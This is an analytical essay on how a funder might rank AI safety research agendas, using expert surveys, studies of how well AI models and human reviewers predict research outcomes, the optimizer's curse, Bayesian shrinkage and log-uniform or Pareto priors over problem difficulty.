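O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked technical research on AI reliability and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to take part, and 53 rated at least one of 105 areas. The experts chose the fields they knew and said, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

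- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The number of raters is in brackets.

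| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
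| 12 | How language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 8.89 |

Work like Agenda A did very well. The area closest to Agenda C, mathematical explanations of why deep networks generalize, came 68th of the 76 areas with enough answers to score. It was rated slightly more tractable than eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer), but its low importance rating pulled it down. Only three people rated it, but they had picked this field as one they knew, so they had no obvious reason to underrate it. Their answers suggest that the funder should question the 50 units it expects from a success at least as hard as it questions C's odds.

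A single expert's score can change the order at the top of the list. If one of the three experts who gave capability forecasting a 5 for importance had answered 4, its promise would have fallen to 19.83, putting it third. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, measured how many raters a stable ranking needs. They drew random samples from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. Samples of 15 experts typically reproduced 12 of the full panel's top 20, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Samples of 55 reproduced 15, and larger ones added little. By that standard, readers can probably use the IAPS survey to tell a leading area from one near the bottom, but they cannot use it to tell first place from fourth.

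The published list of the 15 most promising areas also doesn't follow the stated rule, which required an average of at least 4 on both questions. The areas in 11th and 12th place had tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule would replace them with the areas in 16th and 19th place, which concern communication among AI systems and training AI to respect a plurality of values.

Another 29 areas have no score because fewer than three people answered one of the questions. They include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and all research on systems other than language models. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also have no score, although such automation could determine how much time is left for all the other research. A funder who reads only the ranking might assume that these areas scored low.

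Ranking areas by average score hides which ones experts disagree about most. Twelve experts rated AI architectures designed to allow proofs of safety, and the area ranked 45th with middling scores. Its tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, which is possible only if at least one expert strongly agreed that $10 million would help and at least one strongly disagreed. Experts agreed most about monitoring, detection and evaluation, partly because ratings that average close to the maximum of 5 can't vary much.

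### How the definitions shaped the order

Judging tractability by what $10 million could achieve over two years puts slow or expensive work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They list eliciting latent knowledge and the study of how models reason among the areas they consider highly important but not tractable on that scale. Both areas averaged above 3, the neutral point, so the raters leaned slightly toward thinking that $10 million would bring measurable advances, and "not tractable" is too strong. Raters asked about $100 million over ten years could have ranked the areas quite differently.

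The two questions also measure different things: importance is about solving an area's core problems, while tractability is about making measurable advances. An area where $10 million reliably buys 1 percent of a solution could score as well on tractability as one where it buys half, and Agenda C could score well without ever reaching a payoff. Multiplying the answers therefore does not give even a rough expected value of funding an area.

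The importance question also has a ceiling, because someone who thinks an area would prevent a few hundred deaths and someone who thinks it would prevent human extinction can both strongly agree with the statement. The statement does at least specify the kind of harm. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers use "alignment" for several ideals, including avoiding an AI takeover, and that these ideals call for competing technical work. If a survey asked only what matters most for alignment, raters might rank the same areas for different purposes.

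### The AI security ranking of July 2026

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, dealt with the ceiling by stretching the scale. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of security projects from 1 to 5, and the organizers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The organizers then calculated

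cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The last term assumes that all efforts on a problem share the credit equally. If nine groups already work on something, a tenth group gets 10% of the value. This lowers the scores of crowded areas, but it can also overrate an area that others have avoided for good reason.

Rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness had little in common:

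| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance and the resource hub first for cost-effectiveness. Of the original projects, only auditing protocols made the top ten on both measures. Confidential computing was rated important but hard both here and in the IAPS survey, where it scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. This agreement is modest evidence that the result does not depend on one panel or scale.

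The stretched scale gives each rating of 5 a lot of weight. With all 14 experts voting, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by 6.4 points, more than the 4.2 points that separated first place from fourth. Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They also disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits and could profit if people adopt the recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the paper with this conflict in mind.

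### What a rank leaves out

Multiplying or averaging ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal. Moving from 4 to 5 raises importance by a quarter on the IAPS scale but multiplies it by ten on the security scale. If the IAPS survey had used the security scale for importance and left the tractability ratings unchanged, the study of how models reason would have climbed from 12th place to second, with a score of 100 × 3.5 = 350. If one of its three raters had then rated its importance 4 instead of 5, the score would have fallen to 245.

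Stretching the scale changes the ranking of the funder's five agendas just as much. E now scores 300, C scores 200, A scores 50, D scores 40 and F scores 0, so A falls from first to third even though no rating has changed. Neither scale is correct for every decision. The funder values a success at C at 50 units and a full budget of testing at 10, a ratio of five that ratings of 5 and 4 cannot express. Only the easy comparisons, such as A over D and E over C, stay the same under every rescaling. If the choice depends on any other pair, the funder is back to estimating how much more one success is worth than the other.

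A ranking also does not show how much to spend on each agenda. Three agendas worth 10, 9 and 8 units have the same order as three worth 10, 1 and 0.5. A funder that divided its money equally would lose little in the first case but waste most of the money in the second. The promise scores do not help, since a score of 21.25 instead of 20.22 is no reason to give an area 5 percent more money.

Experts can also agree because they follow the same fashions. An earlier paper in the CHNRI series lists what a crowd needs for its collective opinion to be useful, including members who have private information and are independent of one another. Alignment researchers often read the same papers and apply to the same funders. The IAPS team recruited mainly by inviting people whose papers it had cited as examples of each area. This brought in knowledgeable people who had already committed their careers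 to those areas. If funders have favored work with quick, visible results, as Wentworth argues, more of the available experts will have built their careers on such work.

A larger panel would not solve this. Yoshida and colleagues tested when a ranking stops changing as more people of the same kind join, but a ranking can be stable because those people share a mistake. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* treats similar output from ChatGPT as support for the priorities of its 42 experts, but a model trained on what experts write is not an independent check, because it could easily repeat the ideas that are fashionable among them. A panel from a neighboring field, such as statistics or computer security, would be more informative if it ranked the same agendas without seeing the first panel's scores. Even then, we would have to compare both rankings with later results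 to learn whether either does better than chance.

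## How well research success can be predicted, and how far to discount a guess

Several research teams have compared predictions about research with the outcomes. None tested agendas like C, and most studied experiments that finish within hours or weeks, but their findings are still the best evidence on whether anyone can rank research better than chance. The findings are easier to judge once we know how much a given amount of accuracy is worth to a funder.

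### What accuracy is worth

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing the option with the highest prediction. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and have a correlation of r, this choice captures, on average, a share r of the best option's gain over the average option. With a correlation of 0.3, it captures 30 percent of that gain.

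To see why, we can scale predictions and outcomes so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, of 1. An option with a prediction of x then has an expected outcome of r × x. The highest of ten predictions averages 1.54, so that option's expected outcome is 1.54r. The highest of ten outcomes also averages 1.54, so choosing the option with the highest prediction yields, on average, r times as much as choosing the one with the best outcome.

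Suppose ten conceptual agendas, including C, each ask the funder for $10 million. An agenda's true value is 50 units times its actual chance of success. Assume that these values average 9 units with a standard deviation of 6, so the average chance is 18 percent. (The figures are invented, and the bell curve is only approximate, since no agenda can be worth less than nothing.)

| Correlation between estimates and true values | Chance of ranking two random agendas correctly | Average value of the top-ranked agenda |
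|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 13.6 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 15.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 18.2 |

Testing (Agenda A) is worth 10 units, so the top-ranked agenda beats it once the correlation passes about 0.11. Even following an adviser who ranks only 60 percent of pairs correctly adds 2.8 units over a random pick, equal to the value of $2.8 million of testing. The middle column comes from the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which also converts results from studies of paired comparisons to the same scale.

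Researchers can only check predictions against outcomes, which depend partly on luck. In this example, the chances of success have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Even if someone knew all of them exactly, their predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with actual successes and failures. Someone with excellent judgment can therefore make predictions that correlate weakly with all-or-nothing results.

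### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Bansal and colleagues studied experiments that take minutes. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares, and then carried them out with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The team asked for changes that would improve the score in half of the ideas, and plausible changes that would worsen it in the rest. Five models then predicted the new scores. After dropping failed runs and unusable predictions, the team analyzed 269 ideas.

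The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an R-squared of 0.49, which means a correlation of 0.70 (the square root of 0.49). By the rule above, the idea it rated highest would capture about 70 percent of the possible gain. For the weakest predictor, Kimi K3, the figure would be 36 percent. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of the ideas but underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, it typically predicted a change of about 1.2.

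Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R-squared of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02. A good record on one problem is therefore weak evidence of skill on another, even within machine learning. The team deliberately included bad ideas, which probably made prediction easier than it would be on a shortlist of serious proposals. But they ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent error may be random variation in training.

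The models were also unreliable at predicting whether their own proposals would work. When they were told to propose an improvement, Claude Fable 5.1's ideas improved the score 88 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62 percent and Kimi K3's 52 percent.

Records of earlier experiments make research results much easier to predict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would help. In five of these settings, the average correlation between the model's ranking of the changes and the true ranking was 0.51 without any records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

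Experience mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. In another, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. This supports the skeptic's premise that people need feedback to develop judgment, and no funder has seen 34 agendas like C through to the end.

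A simple method that looked up the most similar past experiments predicted poorly when those experiments came from other settings, with an average correlation of 0.36. In one case, it predicted that a new variant of the Muon training algorithm would help because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere, but the new setting already used Muon and the change made the results worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without any records. An adviser who compares C with past theories that only sound similar could make the same mistake as the lookup method.

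### Human experts and trained predictors

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with human experts at predicting which of two competing methods from a conference paper would do better on most of the paper's tests. The system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of methods and given access to earlier papers, was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, though the team left out ties, which makes the task easier.

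Experts judged 45 pairs drawn from five topics in language processing, with five researchers from relevant backgrounds assigned to each topic. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the AI system scored 64.4 percent on the same pairs. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent. The upper end would mean a correlation of 0.4, which would be very useful to a funder.

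Wen and colleagues also counted only the best expert on each topic, which raised the score to 60 percent, but they chose those experts using the same 45 pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs on each topic, the luckiest would be right about 69 percent of the time, so the 60 percent is no evidence of skill.

The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, far less than a funder's advisers would spend on a $10 million decision. They were also often misled by ideas that involved complex mathematics but did not work, which is a particular danger when judging a mathematical theory like C.

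The AI system's advantage may not carry over to new research either. It was right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas (63.6 percent). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also found that training matters more than size. A small trained model picked the better of two methods 77.1 percent of the time, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5. But the study used only pairs with clearly different scores, and its training and test examples came from the same years. A funder will face some close choices and has to predict research that comes after all the available examples.

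### Ratings before and after the work

The 33 unpublished ideas came from an unusually direct test of how well people judge proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written the other 24. Reviewers had already rated the ideas on a ten-point scale, and 58 new reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

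The average overall rating fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI's ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas. The correlation between the early and late ratings was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.3 for the AI's ideas and almost 0.6 for the human ones, or negative for both.

Si and colleagues found one likely cause in the reviewers' comments. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and rated how exciting that would be. After seeing the results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had raised earlier. Advisers could make the same mistake with C, letting the appeal of a finished theory raise their estimate of its chances. A funder can guard against this by asking separately about the chance of success and its value.

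### Grant review

Grant panels face a problem more like the funder's, because they judge projects that run for years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, gives applications a percentile score, and lower is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarizes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer patents. The difference in citations remained after the analysts controlled for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something beyond the applicants' credentials.

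Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed 102,740 of these grants, those with scores of 20 or better. NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, the correlation between scores and later productivity was only about 0.09, and 17 percent of those with a perfect score produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the best fifth of applications and choose among them by lottery.

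The two results are compatible because ranking strong proposals is harder than separating strong from weak ones. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that studies of funded grants cannot fairly test reviewers. NIH mostly funds applications within a narrow range of scores, and the few it funds with worse scores are not typical of other applications with those scores. NIH also asks applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the project that runs is not quite the one the panel scored.

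Reviewers' scores can look less predictive than they are when only funded projects are studied, because those projects' scores span a narrow range. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, the scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, compared with about 29 for the percentiles of all applicants. If scores were related to productivity in the same way across the whole range, the correlation for all applicants would be about 0.4. Nobody can check this estimate, because nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have produced. But it suggests that a funder screening 100 proposals could get much more from its advisers than one choosing among five finalists.

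Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications and found that an application's outcome depended more on who reviewed it than on the proposed research. The range was narrow here too, since NIH had eventually funded all of the proposals, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*.

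Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders. For single reviewers, they cite earlier figures of 0.17 to 0.37. Only 3 percent of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently more critical than others, so removing the harshest reviewers would not reduce it much.

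Adding reviewers would help more, because their random errors partly cancel out. A score's correlation with any outcome cannot normally exceed the square root of the score's reliability. One of the figures that Hesselberg and colleagues cite for a single reviewer's reliability is 0.26, which puts the limit at 0.51. Averaging the scores of five such reviewers raises the reliability to 0.64 and the limit to 0.80. But averaging does not remove mistakes that all five share.

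Experts' shared tendency to mark down novel proposals would affect C directly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 medical experts judge 150 research proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. A proposal that was one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. This penalty would be justified if novel proposals fail more often, but the ratings alone don't show whether they do. If the experts were wrong to penalize novelty, a funder relying on people like them would undervalue preparadigmatic work.

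### How far the evidence is from Agenda C

Long-range technology forecasts cover a more relevant time span. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right. Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident outside those two fields. But they listed only innovations they considered likely, so we cannot tell from their record whether they could have ranked likely and unlikely innovations better than chance.

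The table puts the main studies on one scale, using the pair formula for Wen and colleagues.

| Who predicted | What came before the result | Measure of success | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Bansal and colleagues) | Up to 15 minutes of computing | Task score | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records from the same setting (Wang and colleagues) | About 65 hours on one AI chip, on average | Test score or speed | 0.77 |
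| Trained AI system (Wen and colleagues) | The work behind a conference paper | Test scores | About 0.75 |
| Panels of five experts (Wen and colleagues) | The same | The same | About 0 |
| Reviewers of human ideas (Si and colleagues) | About 100 hours of work | Later reviewers' ratings | 0.16 |
| NIH panels, best fifth of scores (Fang and colleagues) | Years of research | Citations | 0.09 |
| Advisers on Agenda C | Possibly more than a decade | None agreed | Unknown |

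All the high accuracy figures in the table come from AI systems and all the low ones from people, so the table does not establish that accuracy falls steadily as research gets slower. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts did no better than chance even though the research had standard tests and a short wait for results.

Measures of success also differ, and a citation count does not measure payoff. An AI predictor for agendas like C would also have nothing to learn from, because there are no finished agendas with known payoffs.

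The evidence therefore does not support the claim that nobody can rank research better than chance, but it does not refute that claim for C. A correlation between 0 and 0.3 seems a reasonable working assumption for conceptual agendas, though no study has measured it. In the ten-agenda example, ranking adds nothing at a correlation of 0 and 2.8 units at 0.3. Ranking is still worth doing because it costs little next to a $10 million grant. The larger danger is that the funder will take the size of the estimates literally.

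### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate on a list is usually too high, even if no adviser is biased. Every estimate contains some error, and the top-ranked agenda is more likely than the others to have an error in its favor. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the term seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

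Suppose three agendas are each worth exactly 9 units, and the funder's estimates have no bias but a typical error of 6. The highest of the three estimates will average 14.1 units, which is 5.1 more than the agenda is worth. With 30 such agendas, the highest estimate would average about 21. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average overestimate at 0.85 times the typical error with three options and about twice the typical error with 30. The highest estimate therefore becomes less reliable as the funder compares more agendas.

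Real differences between the options reduce the problem, because an agenda that is far better than its rivals will usually rank first on merit rather than luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results from the original paper, but in the corrected figures, disappointment still falls as the true values move further apart.

The curse can be very large at the levels of accuracy that seem plausible for C. In the ten-agenda example, a correlation of 0.3 implies a typical error of about 19 units. The highest estimate would average around 40, which would mean an 80 percent chance of success, but the agenda with that estimate would be worth only 11.8.

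Even so, the funder would be right to choose that agenda over the other nine, because when all estimates are equally noisy, the agenda with the highest estimate is the best bet. Correcting for the curse changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others, or when the funder compares the winner with something outside the list, such as testing.

### Shrinking an estimate toward its class

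Smith and Winkler proposed to correct estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with a prior. The result is called shrinkage: a noisy estimate moves toward the average of its class, and moves further the noisier it is. If the true values in the class have average m and standard deviation s, and an estimate x has a typical error of e, then

adjusted value = m + w × (x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

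The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a wild guess. Return to the class of conceptual agendas, where m is 9 and s is 6, and take two estimates:

- An estimate of 12 with an error of 2 has a weight of 36/40, or 0.9. It becomes 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 11.7.
- An estimate of 40 with an error of 30 has a weight of 36/936, or about 0.04. It becomes 9 + 0.04 × 31, or about 10.2.

The order reverses because the second adviser's estimate, though more than three times as high, is so uncertain that it hardly changes what the funder already believed about such agendas.

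The same method applies to the earlier guess that C's chance of success is 25 percent but "could easily be 10 or 40". A 25 percent chance is worth 12.5 units, and the range suggests an error of about 7.5 units. The adjusted value is 10.4 units, equivalent to a 21 percent chance. C still beats testing, but its lead shrinks from 2.5 units to 0.4.

Funders who do not know the typical error of their estimates can use a track record to estimate the weight w, which equals the square of the correlation between estimates and true values. If the correlation is 0.3, they should keep only 9 percent of the difference between an agenda's estimate and the class average. Choosing agendas by these estimates still captures 30 percent of the gain that perfect estimates would give.

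Anyone using the AI models' predictions in Bansal and colleagues' study should have shrunk them, even though the models underestimated large effects. That underestimate was found by starting from ideas that turned out to have large effects, which nobody can pick out in advance. A funder starts from the prediction and wants to know the likely effect, which can be calculated from the study's figures. For Opus 5.5, dividing the R-squared of 0.49 by the slope of the fitted line, 0.61, gives 0.80, so the actual effects were on average about 80 percent as large as the model predicted. For Kimi K3 the figure is 62 percent.

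### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to giving in a 2011 essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. Donors who fund whatever has the highest estimated value will favor charities with very high but poorly supported estimates. Karnofsky argued that donors should combine each estimate with a prior about how much good a charity is likely to do, and give more weight to estimates backed by strong evidence.

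If the typical error is always as large as the estimate itself, raising the estimate eventually lowers its discounted value. In the class above, an estimate of 12 becomes 9.6 and an estimate of 20 becomes 9.9, but 40 becomes 9.7 and 100 becomes 9.3. No estimate with this much error, however large, could raise an agenda above the 10 units that testing provides. C's supporters could make a stronger case only by reducing the error, for example by proving a smaller version of the theory first.

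### Choosing the prior

The corrected values depend on the class average, especially when the original estimates are noisy. If conceptual agendas averaged 12 units instead of 9, the precise estimate of 12 would stay at 12, while the noisy estimate of 40 would become 13.1 and rank first again. The order changes once the class average exceeds about 10.8. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the general point that the Bayesian correction is sure to remove the bias only if the prior matches the true distribution of values.

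Advisers who put C in different reference classes will therefore shrink its estimate toward different averages. A funder could instead shrink toward the average of the estimates it has received, but if all ten teams are optimistic about their own work, that average will be too high. Shrinkage reduces errors that differ from one estimate to the next, but not an error they all share.

The funder also has to decide how much error to assume in each estimate. If the adviser who estimated 40 units had claimed an error of 10 instead of 30, the adjusted value would be 17.2, compared with the rival's 11.7. Accepting advisers' own error figures would therefore reward overconfidence. It is safer for the funder to set the errors itself, using the same rules for every agenda and assuming larger errors for plans with more untested steps.

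It is also a mistake to shrink an estimate twice. If an adviser started from the success rate of similar agendas and adjusted from there, their estimate already includes a prior, and shrinking it again would pull it too close to the average. The funder should ask for either the adviser's final judgment or their reading of the evidence about this agenda alone, and shrink only the latter.

### When a few agendas are worth far more than the rest

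The formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve, on which very high values are very rare. In a class with an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 6, a value of 40 is more than five standard deviations above the average, so the formula attributes most of an estimate that high to error. But the value of research may not follow a bell curve. Among the roughly 130,000 NIH grants, the median grant led to 116 citations and the average grant to 291, because a small number of grants led to thousands. If true values are similarly "heavy-tailed", the formula can shrink the estimate for a real breakthrough far too much.

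Comparing the bell curve with a second invented class shows when this matters. The second class has the same average and standard deviation, but about 1 agenda in 84 is worth 50 units, the value of an agenda certain to succeed. The others average 8.5 units with a standard deviation of 4.

| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value, bell curve | Adjusted value, rare breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
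| 12 | 2 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 30 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 27.3 | 49.9 |

The objection is correct for estimates backed by good evidence. When the error is 5, an ordinary agenda would almost never receive an estimate of 40, so the funder has probably found one of the rare breakthroughs, yet the standard formula would cut its value nearly in half. When the error is 30, ordinary agendas often receive such estimates, so the possibility of a breakthrough is no reason to take the estimate more seriously.

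Statisticians can avoid choosing one shape in advance. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model that gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor as well as a spread common to all of them, so it can shrink some estimates less than others. Learning those factors from data requires a set of comparable results with known errors. A funder of conceptual alignment research has to guess how common breakthroughs are instead.

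Guessing the right class matters less than having an estimate with a small error. For the estimate of 40 with an error of 30, switching classes changes the adjusted value by only 0.3 units. If further investigation cut the error to 10 and left the estimate at 40, the adjusted value would rise by 7 units in the first class and 16 in the second.

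## Estimating the chance that research succeeds before a deadline

To shrink an estimate, a funder needs to know how well agendas of the same kind usually do, and nobody knows that for conceptual agendas. But the funder does know how much effort people have already spent on C's problem without solving it. Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to estimate the chance of success from that effort and a rough guess about how hard the problem could be.

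### Difficulty on a logarithmic scale

In the model, every problem has a fixed difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it. Less effort than that does not produce even a partial solution. The model ignores luck and talent, but Cotton-Barratt thinks including them would not change the results much.

Suppose people have spent 100 researcher-years on a theory of generalization, and the funder's $10 million pays for another 100 before the deadline, at $100,000 each. The funder doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D. One way to express this is to give equal probabilities to equal ratios, so that D is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 as between 1,000 and 2,000. This is called a log-uniform distribution. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, then before any work begins,

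chance of success by z units of effort = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Once people have spent z units without success, D must be greater than z. The funder can rule out everything below z and rescale the rest. The chance that a larger total, z′, will be enough is then

[ln(z′/x) − ln(z/x)] / [ln(y/x) − ln(z/x)] = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z).

The lower limit x cancels out. If y is 3,000 researcher-years, C's chance is ln(200/100) / ln(3,000/100) = 0.69 / 3.40, or 20 percent.

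Counting doublings gives the same answer without logarithms. Going from 100 to 3,000 researcher-years takes 4.9 doublings of the total effort. Each doubling is equally likely to bring success, and the grant pays for one, so the chance is about 20 percent. If y is 30,000, there are 8.2 doublings left and the chance is 12 percent.

A tenfold mistake about y therefore changes the answer by less than a factor of two. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt calls this fortunate, because the amount of work still needed is the hardest input to guess. He expects the model's assumptions to throw the estimate off by perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases. That would be accurate enough to choose between options that differ by a factor of ten, but not to decide on C, whose break-even probability is 20 percent.

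### Choosing the inputs

Cotton-Barratt designed the model for people so unsure of a problem's difficulty that they would give any tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000, at most about a 30 percent chance of containing it. An initial estimate that C would need between 30 and 3,000 researcher-years is more certain than that, because it gives each tenfold half of the range a 50 percent chance. To meet the 30 percent condition, y has to be about 2,150 times x. If the range starts at 30 researcher-years, it ends near 65,000, and the grant's chance of success is 11 percent. If it starts at 1, it ends near 2,150, and the chance is 23 percent. The two ranges are equally uncertain but lead to opposite decisions about the grant.

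Misjudging past effort can distort the estimate more than misjudging y. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, a post that invites readers to try a simplified version of the model, recommends counting everything that goes toward a problem, including unpaid work and a share of any related research. Suppose counting relevant work in statistics raises C's total from 100 researcher-years to 1,000. The grant would then increase total effort by a tenth instead of doubling it. The chance of success would fall from 20 to 9 percent if y stays at 3,000, and to 3 percent if y also rises tenfold.

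The same post includes an estimate for anti-ageing medicine. Its author guessed that a 20 percent chance of success would take 300 times the effort to date, having judged 10 times too little and 10,000 times more than enough. The author's previous estimate, made for a conference talk, was a couple of orders of magnitude more favorable. Changing the multiple from 10 to 10,000 changes the result only fourfold, so most of the gap between the two estimates probably came from guesses about current spending and the benefits of a cure.

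The model can also be wrong about the near future. Suppose confirming any theory of generalization would take 80 researcher-years of routine experiments after someone had found the central idea. The grant would then leave only 20 researcher-years for finding the idea, and C's chance of success would fall to about 5 percent.

Partial progress is hard to use as evidence. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single question may contain nearly all of a project's difficulty. A team that has answered four of its five questions may therefore be much less than 80 percent finished.

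### Problems that may have no solution

So far the calculation has assumed that C's problem can be solved. But there may be no general theory of how neural networks generalize, only a long list of facts about particular networks. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on when AGI might arrive, Davidson initially assigns a 10 to 20 percent probability to AGI being impossible. A funder might reasonably assign a higher probability, say 30 percent, to C's problem being unsolvable.

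In a hypothetical set of 1,000 agendas that looked just like C before any work began, 300 are insoluble, and the difficulties of the other 700 are log-uniform between 30 and 3,000 researcher-years.

1. The first 100 researcher-years solve 183 of the 700. C is still unsolved, so it is not one of them.
2. That leaves 817 agendas, of which 300 are insoluble and 517 can still succeed.
3. The next 100 researcher-years solve 105 of the 517.
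4. C's chance is 105 / 817, or 13 percent.

The failure so far has raised the chance that C is insoluble from 30 percent to 37 percent (300 / 817). The change is small because 100 researcher-years would usually not have been enough even for a soluble problem. The failure would be more informative if the lower limit x were low enough to make a solution plausible from the first researcher-year. C would then have an even chance of being insoluble and only a 10 percent chance of success.

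### Pareto priors

A log-uniform prior needs an upper limit, which the funder may have no basis for choosing. A Pareto distribution has none. Under this prior, the chance that a problem is still unsolved falls as a power of the total effort:

chance of success by z′, given none by z = 1 − (z/z′)^α.

The number α is called the shape, and a higher shape puts more probability on early success. For C, a shape of 1 gives 1 − 100/200, or 50 percent, and a shape of 0.5 gives 29 percent.

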